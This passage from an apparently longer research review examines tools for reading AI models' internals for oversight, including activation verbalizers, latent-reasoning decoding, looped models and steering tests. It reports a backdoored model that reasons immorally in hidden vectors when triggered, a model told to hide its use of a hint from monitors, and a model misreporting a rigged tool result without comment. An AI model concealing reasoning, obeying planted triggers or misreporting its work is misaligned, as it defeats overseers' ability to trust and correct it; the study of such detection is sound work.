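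| Named person | The text mentions a Korean historical figure called Jungjong |
| Specific detail | The text refers to a work called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" |

The last claim was false, because the passage never names that source. In general, claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and most false claims were still related to the subject.

The training objective helps explain this pattern. A text that names the wrong book about the right dynasty probably produces an activation quite close to the true one, so inventing the title adds little reconstruction error. A false detail may even improve reconstruction by helping to convey the theme. When the researchers deleted false but related claims from descriptions, reconstruction suffered more than when they deleted unrelated ones.

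Repetition is a second clue that a claim is true. The team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. The verbalizer samples each description separately, so it would have to invent the same false claim by chance each time, whereas a subject the network represents tends to persist from token to token.

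To see how much this can help, suppose half of all specific claims are true, and that 60% of true claims recur but only 20% of false ones. A recurring claim is then true with probability

> (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

These figures are made up, but they show why repetition should raise an auditor's confidence without proving the claim. Neighbouring activations also come from nearly the same context, and the same verbalizer translates them all. If it tends to mention safety tests whenever a conversation looks dramatic, it will repeat that mistake across neighbouring activations.

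On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstructor's error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy on individual transcripts to show whether a single claim was true. One reason is that related false claims help reconstruction, as just described. Another is that a true claim may add nothing if another sentence already implies it.

These findings all concern claims about the text, because only those have a known answer. Claims about the model's thinking, such as "the model suspects that the user is lying", may be more or less reliable than claims about the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading descriptions for themes and confirming them by independent methods before fully trusting them. Lin and Chanin, who host NLAs for two open models on the website Neuronpedia, ask other researchers for reliable benchmarks that aren't easy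 to game (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

### Asking a question or letting it talk

An oracle answers a question about an activation, while an NLA describes the activation without being asked a question. An auditor who already suspects a particular property may prefer the oracle, since an NLA may never mention that property. But an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can produce a plausible yes from the question alone. If an NLA mentions Russian, that is better evidence, because nothing in its instructions suggested it.

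Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers into oracles and found that cues in a question can badly mislead them. Simple changes to a question's wording moved scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. In one case, the transcript involved a request to bypass electronic locks. When the researchers asked why the assistant had answered as it did, the oracle's answer was a fabricated story about how memorable a brand name was.

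Neither tool can describe everything. Some information may exist in a form that a model can't put into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. A verbalizer made from a copy of that model could also be unable to name it.

What an NLA reveals also depends on which layer it reads. Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but it revealed some secret words more reliably when they gave it activations from earlier layers. Their improved version, which reads 28 layers at once, does better on most of their tests, but not on judging whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer.

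### Does the description come from the activation?

The most serious objection to all these tools is that a verbalizer's output may contain little information about the network. The verbalizer could reconstruct the prompt from the activation and then describe the prompt, or it could produce the answer from its own training. Either way, an overseer would learn nothing more than they could by giving the prompt to another model.

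*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility. The paper uses "privileged information" to mean what someone can learn from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. The first test used a standard benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency. A LatentQA reader for Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from activations, and the same Llama model also answered 64% correctly from the text alone. For a second model, Ministral, accuracy was 61% from activations and 68% from the text alone.

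Next, the researchers trained a separate model to turn activations back into the original text, and had an ordinary language model answer from the recovered text. When they used activations from every token, this method did about as well as the LatentQA reader on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could also succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from that.

For a harder test, they invented 'people' and trained only the target model on facts about them. A verbalizer that really read the target's knowledge should be able to report these facts. In one version of the data, the facts fitted the usual associations of each name. In another, the researchers shuffled them, and in a third, they made up the names and the answers too. For the question of where a person came from, the results were:

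| Facts the target model had learned | LatentQA reader | Text alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical for the name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Entirely invented | 0% | 0% |

The 72% result held only when the facts matched the stereotypes associated with the names. On the shuffled data, the readers' answers fitted those stereotypes better than they fitted what the target had learned. Li and colleagues then reversed the test, using a verbalizer that had learned the invented facts and a target that had not. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but the LatentQA reader gave answers matching the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Lucky guesses from a short list of options may account for part of this, but the result suggests that the verbalizer was reporting what it had learned itself.

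The experiment could be unfair to verbalizers because a fact that a model can recall when asked need not be present in its activations when it merely processes a name. In a related test, linear probes did only about as well as the LatentQA reader, so the activations may have contained little of the relevant information.

### The replies

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test with activation oracles. The target models had learned facts about 100 invented people that the oracles had not. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. The prompt contained only a name, so the extra correct answers had to come from the target's activations. The scores are low, but they show that a verbalizer can read some information that is in neither the text nor its own weights.

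Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA has less opportunity to infer things than a model reading the whole transcript, because it receives a single activation. They concede that it could still describe structure that isn't there. One of their tests is also open to Li and colleagues' objection. To investigate a deliberately misaligned model, they built the NLA from a copy of that model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained the secret. An auditor can still benefit from a copy that reveals something the original doesn't disclose, but this doesn't show that the secret was in the activation the verbalizer was reading.

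A developer can separate the two sources by reading a fine-tuned model with a verbalizer made from the version before fine-tuning, since that verbalizer has not been trained on what fine-tuning added. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that NLAs carry over to lightly fine-tuned versions of a model with little loss of FVE, so this control is practical for small changes. It would be harder to use on a secret the model learned in its original training.

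Bazzani and Mossing give the most direct reply so far. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. The model read either the document itself or only NLA descriptions of four to eight randomly chosen activations from it. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the document.

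Li and colleagues' first benchmark failed this same comparison, in which one model answers in both conditions. Qwen's activations evidently contain clues about a writer that Qwen fails to use when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the information is privileged only relative to Qwen. An overseer with access to Opus could have it read the essay and skip the activations. An NLA would be most useful for the strongest models, since there may be no stronger model to read the text. These tasks can't test that use, because the strongest models already do well from the text.

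### Telling true accounts from near misses

An overseer also needs to reject a false account that resembles the true one. Denamganaï tested this with real conversations and the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a model wrote a short true account and up to eight fluent false versions that changed one or two claims. A judge model then had to identify the true account using either the NLA's description or the transcript.

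The score corrects for accounts that look right without any evidence. Denamganaï first measured how well the judge did with a description of some other conversation, then calculated how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the correct description covered:

> gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

Using NLA descriptions of Qwen's activations, the judge scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.56, a gain of about 12%. The gain was about 25% for Gemma, and 92% to 100% when the judge had the transcript. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at this task, as the training objective would lead one to expect. The reconstructor has to get close to the original activation, and nothing penalises a description for also fitting a slightly different story.

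Other tools that turn activations into words did no better. On Gemma, an activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, although Denamganaï asked it only to "Describe this text" and used activations from a layer it hadn't been trained on. A list of words from the logit lens gave a gain of at most 7%.

A more important test is whether NLA descriptions reveal things that an overseer can't determine from the transcript. Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions and reran them without the hints to find out which answers the hints had changed. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges could infer little from them about whether it had caused the answer. Both models are small, and NLAs for frontier models may do better. But for a suspicion that an auditor can name and label in advance,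 a probe is the better choice, and the lack of any mention in an NLA description is very weak evidence against the suspicion.

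## Reading models that reason in vectors

So far, an auditor has always had some text to work with, but latent reasoning models write nothing until the answer. They pass vectors from one reasoning step to the next instead. Researchers have mostly studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, and nearly all the evidence comes from versions with 124 million to 8 billion parameters.

### From written steps to state vectors

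Where an ordinary model takes each written token back in as its next input, Coconut and CODI take back a whole vector. In a simplified version of the notation that Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) use in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, the recurrence is

> h_t = F(x, e₁, …, e_t)
>
> e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

Here x is the embedded question, and F runs the whole network and returns the final-layer vector at the last position. The function g turns that vector into the next input. In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged, while in CODI it is a small trained two-layer network. Each h_t is a *state vector*, also called a continuous thought. After a fixed number of state vectors, usually six, a marker ends the latent reasoning and the model writes its answer in words.

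Six state vectors give the model six more passes through all its layers, each building on the last, with nothing written down.

Both designs learn from written solutions. An example in Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, has Carmen taking 10 minutes over each crossword and 5 over each sudoku, and solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. Coconut starts as a model that writes out every step, and training then replaces the steps one at a time:

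| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer, 70 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | State vectors, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | State vectors, then 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | State vectors only |

The loss covers only the text that remains:

> loss = −Σ log p(written token | question, state vectors, earlier text)

State vectors are trained only to make the text after them easier to predict, and nothing in the training objective specifies what they should contain.

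CODI instead trains one model to solve each problem both in words and in vectors. Its loss adds the error in each mode to the distance between the activations that the two modes produce just before the answer. The distance term pushes the vector mode toward the activations that written reasoning would have produced at that point.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared four models built on Llama 3.2 1B on a set of grade-school maths problems. The model that reasoned in words solved 59.4% of them, CODI 56.0%, Coconut 35.7%, and a model that answered immediately 30.1%. CODI's advantage over written reasoning is speed, as it took about 13 steps per problem instead of about 30.

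### Does the model need its vectors?

A state vector is worth reading only if the model uses it. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early, after zero to five vectors, and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six. On maths, the models needed at least some of their vectors. On two logic datasets, where the model has to follow chains of statements like "every cat is a carnivore", they rarely needed any. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning on the same two datasets.

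This was surprising, because Coconut does very well on one of those logic datasets, and its inventors had attributed this to the state vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained more models that could answer immediately, reason in words first, or reason in vectors first, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic problems, Coconut did no better with its vectors than without them, and CODI's scores with and without vectors were within 0.4 percentage points of each other, so the advantage had come from training on worked solutions.

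The three-mode design comes from a short research sprint in late 2025, which applied standard interpretability tools to a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. On GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, the model solved 36.7% of problems when it answered immediately, 41.6% when it reasoned in vectors and 42.1% when it reasoned in words. Reasoning in vectors raised accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3% on an easier arithmetic set but made no difference on commonsense questions.

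A model can do a lot of its work while it processes the question, before it produces the first state vector. An auditor who reads only the state vectors would miss that work, and on some tasks those vectors hardly affect the answer.

### Decoding arithmetic

The sprint's researchers looked for the intermediate results of three-step problems. In a typical problem, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits another 2. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The researchers filled 20 templates of this kind with different numbers to make 1,000 problems and applied the logit lens to the six state vectors. The first intermediate result (8) appeared at the third vector and the second (16) at the fifth. Most of the other vectors gave nothing readable.

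They then overwrote vectors with averages from other problems to test whether the model used these values. When the other problems had the same intermediate results, accuracy didn't change. When the results differed, accuracy fell, but only if the researchers overwrote the third or fifth vector. Putting a different second result into the fifth vector made the model give the matching new answer far more often than putting in a random vector did. The model still didn't give the new answer very often, because the question still implied the original one.

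In a further test, they averaged away the specific numbers in the question, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the state vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally, and vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well. So on these problems, the two intermediate results seem to be most of what the vectors contribute, and the logit lens can read both. This is the best example so far of reading latent reasoning and showing that the reading was right, but it covers only one small model doing one kind of arithmetic problem.

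Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the same idea on a wider range of problems, using Coconut and CODI models built on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They took the ten highest-scoring tokens for each state vector and searched backwards from the answer. In Carmen's problem, where the answer is 70, they looked for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for 10 and 3, and for 5 and 8. They counted a solution as found only if every number appeared before the result that depended on it.

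| | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, all numbers found in the vectors | 65% | 8–17% |
| Correct answers, numbers from the question also allowed | 93% | 65–71% |

The second row should be quoted with care. For three of the four models, the vectors mostly contain intermediate results such as 30 and 40, and the search takes the rest from the question. The vectors also rarely contain the operations, so a reader has to work out that 30 came from multiplying 10 by 3. That is easy in school arithmetic but would be much harder if the intermediate results were judgements about a person. Still, the method rarely finds solutions that belong to other problems. When the researchers searched for five random solutions of that kind, the best of them turned up only 2% to 8% of the time.

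When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of cases, even with the question's numbers allowed. A lower rate is unsurprising here, because a model that answers wrongly has often not followed a correct solution. But it means that whoever runs the search needs to know what to look for, and an overseer usually doesn't.

A second method starts without a known solution. It takes the top number decoded from each state vector and lists every way to get it from earlier numbers with one arithmetic operation. Then it edits the question to test each candidate. If 30 came from 10 × 3, changing Carmen's 3 crosswords to 4 should change the decoded number to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete verified solution for 67% of correct answers when all three edits had to work at each step, and for 93% when one was enough. The rate was up to 62 percentage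 points lower for wrong answers.

This second method is closer to what an auditor needs, but it works only because arithmetic has so few operations that a program can list all the candidates. It also shows only that the decoded number depends on the question. The model may not use that number to reach its answer, because it could be computing the same product somewhere else and taking its answer from there.

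### Models of up to 8 billion parameters

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, made the largest increase in model size, applying Coconut and CODI to Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared the state vectors with the activations of a model writing out the same steps. A linear map could turn one into the other fairly well, and when they put the state vectors through the model's output layer, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. They conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps.

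Their own interventions make me less confident than that:

| Change to the state vectors | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Nudge an early one towards the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace the whole sequence with one from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with another problem's, for comparison | 95.0% |

Swapping in another problem's vectors changed 2.5% of answers, while swapping in another problem's text changed 95%. If the vectors were a compressed chain of thought, the two swaps should have had roughly the same effect. Chang and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the effect, since by their measure the transplanted vectors pushed the model towards the other problem's answer more reliably than transplanted text did. They also describe the early vectors as "causal hubs", but keeping the first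 one reduced the share of changed answers by only two percentage points. The nudge shows that an early vector can influence the answer when someone pushes it in a helpful direction, but not that it normally has much influence.

The evidence about model size is also weaker than the headline suggests. The main text doesn't name the model used for the comparison with written steps or for these interventions. The 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models appear in a later test, in which adjusting the state vectors raised accuracy on maths by 0.4 to 1.8 points. For Qwen3-8B with Coconut, for example, the best adjustment raised GSM8K accuracy from 50.4% to 52.2%. These gains are consistent with the vectors containing useful structure, but achieving them doesn't require being able to read the vectors.

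### A planted bad intention

Arithmetic is convenient for these experiments but not very relevant to safety. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, studied a model that reasons in its vectors about doing harm and then gives an innocent answer, which is closer to what an overseer worries about.

Ramjee took 12,000 short social scenarios and had GPT-4o write a moral and an immoral line of reasoning for each. Ramjee then trained a GPT-2 model in the Coconut style, with two trigger tokens that could appear in the prompt. The first, which I'll call the arming trigger, was paired with immoral reasoning. The second, the release trigger, let that reasoning show up in the answer. Because training gradually replaced the written reasoning with vectors, the finished model wrote only the answer.

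| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in the training data | Moral answers in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

The second row shows the dangerous state, in which the model looks almost normal but gives mostly immoral answers when the release trigger is added. This change lets Ramjee label the state without interpreting any vectors, which is a neat solution to the missing answer key.

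Ramjee trained a linear probe on each of the six state vectors to tell "both triggers" from "release only", then tested it on "arming only" against "neither", where the answers look alike. Accuracy was 89.4% on the first vector (AUROC 0.951) and fell at every step, to 58.3% on the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model first plans the harmful action and then suppresses the plan, so a monitor should focus on the early vectors.

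A simpler explanation is that the probe detected the arming trigger itself. In both the training pair and the test pair, the two sides differ in whether that trigger is in the prompt. Ramjee chose the pairs so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the release trigger, but they don't rule out the arming one. Any trace of a prompt token would probably be strongest in the first vector and fade afterwards, as the probe's accuracy did. To rule this out, one could add a third trigger that appears just as often and has no effect, and check that the probe doesn't respond to it. Ramjee also didn't change the vectors to see whether the immoral answers depended on them.

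The experiment shows that a model can be in a state where one more token makes it misbehave, while its answers give almost no sign of that state. But it is much weaker evidence that anyone has detected bad reasoning in state vectors.

### Decoded patterns that predicted little

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) states that if state vectors encode a model's reasoning, targeted changes to them should meaningfully change its answers. Aswal and colleagues applied this basic requirement to the two best-known patterns that researchers had found in Coconut and CODI.

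The first pattern looks like a search. The Coconut paper used logic problems in which the model has to find a path through a network of made-up categories. After each vector, the experiment stopped the latent reasoning and measured how likely the model was to name each category next. Early on, the model spread its probability over several candidates. Later it concentrated on the ones that led to the target. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model uses the vectors to explore several paths at once.

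The second pattern looks like a scratchpad. When CODI does arithmetic, the logit lens shows correct intermediate results, often alternating with uninformative tokens, as if the model stored a number at one step and computed at the next.

Aswal and colleagues checked whether these patterns also appear in models that lack the supposed mechanism. One control, the pause model, went through Coconut's training but had fixed, learned filler tokens in place of state vectors, so no vector was fed back in. Another, which I'll call mixed Coconut, fed its vectors back as usual, but its training stages were partly shuffled. The researchers then removed the state vectors or filler tokens and measured accuracy again. All the models below except the last use GPT-2.

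| Model and task | Decoded pattern | Accuracy | Accuracy after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut, logic | Search | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Pause model, logic | Search | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Mixed Coconut, logic | Search in reverse | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI, arithmetic | Scratchpad | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause model, arithmetic | Correct results more often than CODI | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed Coconut, arithmetic | Alternation like CODI's | 30.8% | 39.1% |
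| CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | Alternation gone | 44.6% | 23.5% |

The search pattern appeared in two models that did just as well without their vectors or filler tokens. The only model that clearly did worse without them showed the reverse pattern. Someone who read Coconut's vectors and reported a search would have been describing something that had almost no effect on the answer.

The scratchpad pattern was also a poor guide to whether a model needed its vectors. The pause model showed correct intermediate results more often than CODI, but removing the vectors lowered its accuracy by only 5 percentage points, compared with 16 for CODI. Mixed Coconut showed a similar alternation and improved without its vectors. In CODI on Llama, the alternation disappeared, yet removing the vectors roughly halved accuracy. Attention to the state vectors was a poor guide too, since the pause model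 attended to its filler tokens on the logic problems but didn't need them.

The vectors may still influence the answer even when a model keeps its accuracy without them, because the model may have switched to another way of reaching it. In arithmetic tests, Aswal and colleagues ran GPT-2 models on one problem, then gave them a different one and copied in all the state vectors from the first. In Coconut and CODI, this restored the first problem's output better than copying in anything else. They conclude that the vectors' influence is a matter of degree, varies with the task and the training method, and tends to be concentrated in a few directions within each vector. Researchers have to measure this influence by intervening, because none of the decoded patterns showed how large it was.

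This criticism applies less to the sprint's findings than to most others, because the researchers intervened on the vectors they had decoded and the answer often changed as predicted. Without that check, finding a number in a model's vectors doesn't show that the model reasons step by step in them.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report two findings in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* that complicate reading state vectors in order, like a transcript. They replaced one vector at a time with zeros in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K this changed the answer in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several of the models, and the middle steps often mattered most. They also traced how a change at one step affected later ones. In written reasoning each step mostly affected the next, but the effects of a state vector often skipped several steps, and in Coconut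 they frequently went straight from an early vector to the last.

The other complication is that two reasonable ways of reading the same vectors disagreed. On yes-or-no questions, Li and colleagues measured how undecided the model was at each step:

> indecision = min(p_yes, p_no)

In one study, researchers chose questions that the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. They measured how undecided it was by the probability of the less likely answer, so a model that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 scores 0.1, and an evenly split one scores 0.5. When they scored the two answers in a fixed answer format, the model seemed to have settled on one almost from the start. When they fed each vector into a separate prompt and measured the next-token probabilities, both answers remained possible until the last step. The two methods would therefore give an auditor different estimates of when the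 model settled on an answer.

### Looped models

Looping is the other main way to add hidden reasoning. A looped model runs some or all of its layers several times per token but still writes the token as usual. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, runs all 48 of its layers four times, which gives each token 192 layers' worth of processing. Coconut passes each vector to the next position as a new input, so the reasoning gets longer with every vector. A looped model instead sends the vector back through the same layers at the same token, and the developer usually fixes the number of loops. OpenAI reportedly used this technique in GPT-6 Astra, but there is little research on how to read looped models, and it covers models of up to about 3.5 billion parameters.

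The broadest study, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026), examines eight models from four families and distinguishes two designs. In a carry loop, such as Ouro's, the prompt enters once and afterwards exists only in the looping vector. In a re-read loop, such as the one in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, the vector starts as random noise and the prompt enters again on every pass.

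Looping makes a model's intermediate vectors easier to decode. The logit lens is an approximation in an ordinary transformer, because the output layer was not trained to decode vectors from the middle of the network. In a looped model, every pass ends at the same point in the network as the final pass, so Olszowiec and colleagues could read each pass through the model's own output path. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer had already reached their final value after the first pass. The main exception was Huginn, where only 33% had done so after one pass and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes to reach 90%. These figures barely changed on harder maths problems.

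However, this method shows which word the model is about to write, and the overseer will see that word in a moment anyway. It doesn't show the steps that led to it. For that, results are scarcer and more mixed:

- *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied two lenses to Huginn and found that what they showed depended heavily on which layer of the loop it read and which lens it used. The same vector could give mostly numbers with one lens and something else with the other.
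- BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project, got clearer results on Huginn by passing each vector through the model's final, unlooped layers first. On 732 + 359, the third digit changed from 0 to the correct 9 between passes 22 and 23. The project did no interventions, and again this is the next token changing, with no sign of how the model did the sum.
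- *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) trained looped models on tasks with known intermediate steps. One type gave correct answers although many of the steps were only weakly decodable, especially in the early passes.

The Jacobian lens, which did best at revealing unstated steps in ordinary models, is also unreliable here. Olszowiec and colleagues cite work finding that it fails at the boundaries between loops in Ouro and works for only about two passes in Huginn. However, Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each layer settles into its own steady state, and each pass tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary transformer. If so, a tool fitted to one pass may work on the next, at least in models whose layers settle.

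Interventions may also be harder to interpret. Re-read loops learn to reach the same token from any starting point, and Olszowiec and colleagues found that adding very large amounts of noise to the starting vector had little effect on them. Later passes could likewise erase the effect of a change to an early pass, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that what they changed didn't matter.

Looped models still write out reasoning, but looping may make that text less informative. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested this in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* by running the reasoning version of Ouro-1.4B with its usual four loops and with eight. The prompts included a user's guess at the answer, and the model was told to hide its use of the guess. With eight loops, the monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6%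 on science questions. Five of the eight tasks showed no clear decline, and looped models were no harder to monitor overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Extra loops can therefore make written reasoning leave out more in some settings, but there is no sign yet that looping does so in general.

### Why the good results may not carry over

The successes all come from models that were unusually easy to read, mainly because of how they were trained. Coconut and CODI learn to replace or match written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their vectors contain the numbers in those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their encouraging result may be an artifact of this training, and they expect standard tools to do worse on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. A model that developed its own state vectors through reinforcement learning would be even less likely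 to store its intermediate results in a form that the output layer can read. The results from Huginn hint at this, since it wasn't trained to imitate a written chain of thought and its lens readings are among the least consistent.

Reasoning in vectors may also be harder to read in larger models. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B, the share of answers with a verified solution fell by up to 49 percentage points. For CODI it changed by at most 8 points, so larger models aren't always less readable. But GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B are both tiny by current standards, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

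The tasks are narrow as well. Most of the decoding results come from sums whose intermediate values are single tokens, and for the second decoding method Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept only 460 test problems that met this and similar conditions. The reasoning is also short. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites research in which CODI's intermediate steps were recoverable on short chains, but the model relied on shortcuts for longer ones. *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* points out that scheming is hardly a sensible concept in a model that only does sums, and reports finding no latent reasoning model that performed well on a wide range of tasks. Until someone builds one, nobody can test these tools on the kind of reasoning an overseer would most want to read.

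The current models may also be readable partly because they make so little use of their vectors. They don't consistently beat written reasoning, and on some tasks they don't need the vectors at all. Developers would have a reason to switch to latent reasoning only if it worked much better than this, which would probably require each vector to hold far more than one number from a worked solution.

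## Checking whether a reading is true

In some cases, removing the vectors from a latent reasoning model barely changed its answers, even though researchers had decoded convincing patterns from those vectors. Readings of ordinary models deserve the same suspicion, especially when they are fluent sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can invent details, and its training doesn't check whether what it writes about a model's thinking is true.

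Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore backed up their main findings with other methods. Their paper gives a worked example of each of four checks: comparing the reading with a second tool, changing the activation, changing what the model should believe, and planting a secret. The checks are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for a false reading to pass.

### A second tool

Anthropic's auditors noticed before release that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt told Opus that users couldn't see tool outputs, but also told it to report results accurately. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

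The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus misreported the tool's result because it had worked out 491 while reading the question and later went back to that stored answer. From the transcript alone, Opus could have been lying about what the tool returned. The descriptions did mention deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where Opus misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model was registering a mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

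They then built an attribution graph to check this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the feature for 91 had the stronger effect.

The graph is useful support for the reading because no language model composed it to sound plausible. But it shows only where 491 came from, not whether the model was hiding something, the question a safety team would most want answered. The conclusion that the model was hiding something still depends on where the NLA's text happened to mention deception.

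The NLA's contribution is also less impressive than it looks, because the explanation was easy to guess. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Both models put the right one first in all ten tries. A verbalizer is also a language model, so it could have made the same guess with little help from the activation. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always find a roughly correct explanation for an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, auditors rarely lack hypotheses, and most of their work is finding out which one is true.

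A second tool may also be too vague to show whether a reading is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions generally agreed with sparse autoencoder features but were often much more specific. For example, a "deception" feature would fit both "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the model has noticed that the tool is deceptive".

Evidence from outside the activations is better than agreement between two activation readers, because the readers might share a flaw. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one of these transcripts, the NLA descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, well before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English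 with replies left in the original language. A flaw in the NLA could not have put those examples in the training data. Retraining without them would show whether they caused the behaviour.

### Changing the activation

If a description is right about what an activation does, changing the activation should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Researchers mostly make these changes by patching or steering.

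Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. To test where the Dallas prompt's answer gets decided, a researcher could:

1. Run the model on "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" and record the activation at "Oakland" at one layer.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt and overwrite the activation at "Dallas", at the same layer, with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and see whether the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

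Repeating this for other layers and tokens shows where the information matters. However, a patch carries over everything in the recorded activation, including Oakland itself, so it can't show that "California" caused the effect. Steering adds a chosen vector to the original activation instead of replacing it, which allows a more specific test if the vector itself is specific.

An NLA makes it easy to produce such vectors, because its reconstructor R can turn any text into an activation. The researcher changes one claim in a description, rebuilds an activation from each version, and adds the difference to the original activation h:

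> Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)
>
> h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation, so at 0.5 the vector is half as long as the activation. Subtracting one rebuilt activation from the other also cancels any errors they share.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Attribution graphs had already shown Claude Haiku 3.5 representing "rabbit" at the line break, and the NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit there too. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered at that one token. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some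 of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Patching in the activation rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus. On Haiku 3.5, the same method consistently produced "mouse" with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong layer.

A successful steering test can also mislead. The steering vector came from text full of the word "mouse", so applying it might make Opus more likely to write "mouse" whether or not Opus had planned a rhyme.

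The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem. They put a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd integer. Opus always gave an odd number without the code, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the code, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect, and Opus still answered with a number every time. The researchers didn't add a request for odd numbers to the descriptions, so the vector can't have worked just by promoting a word they had added.

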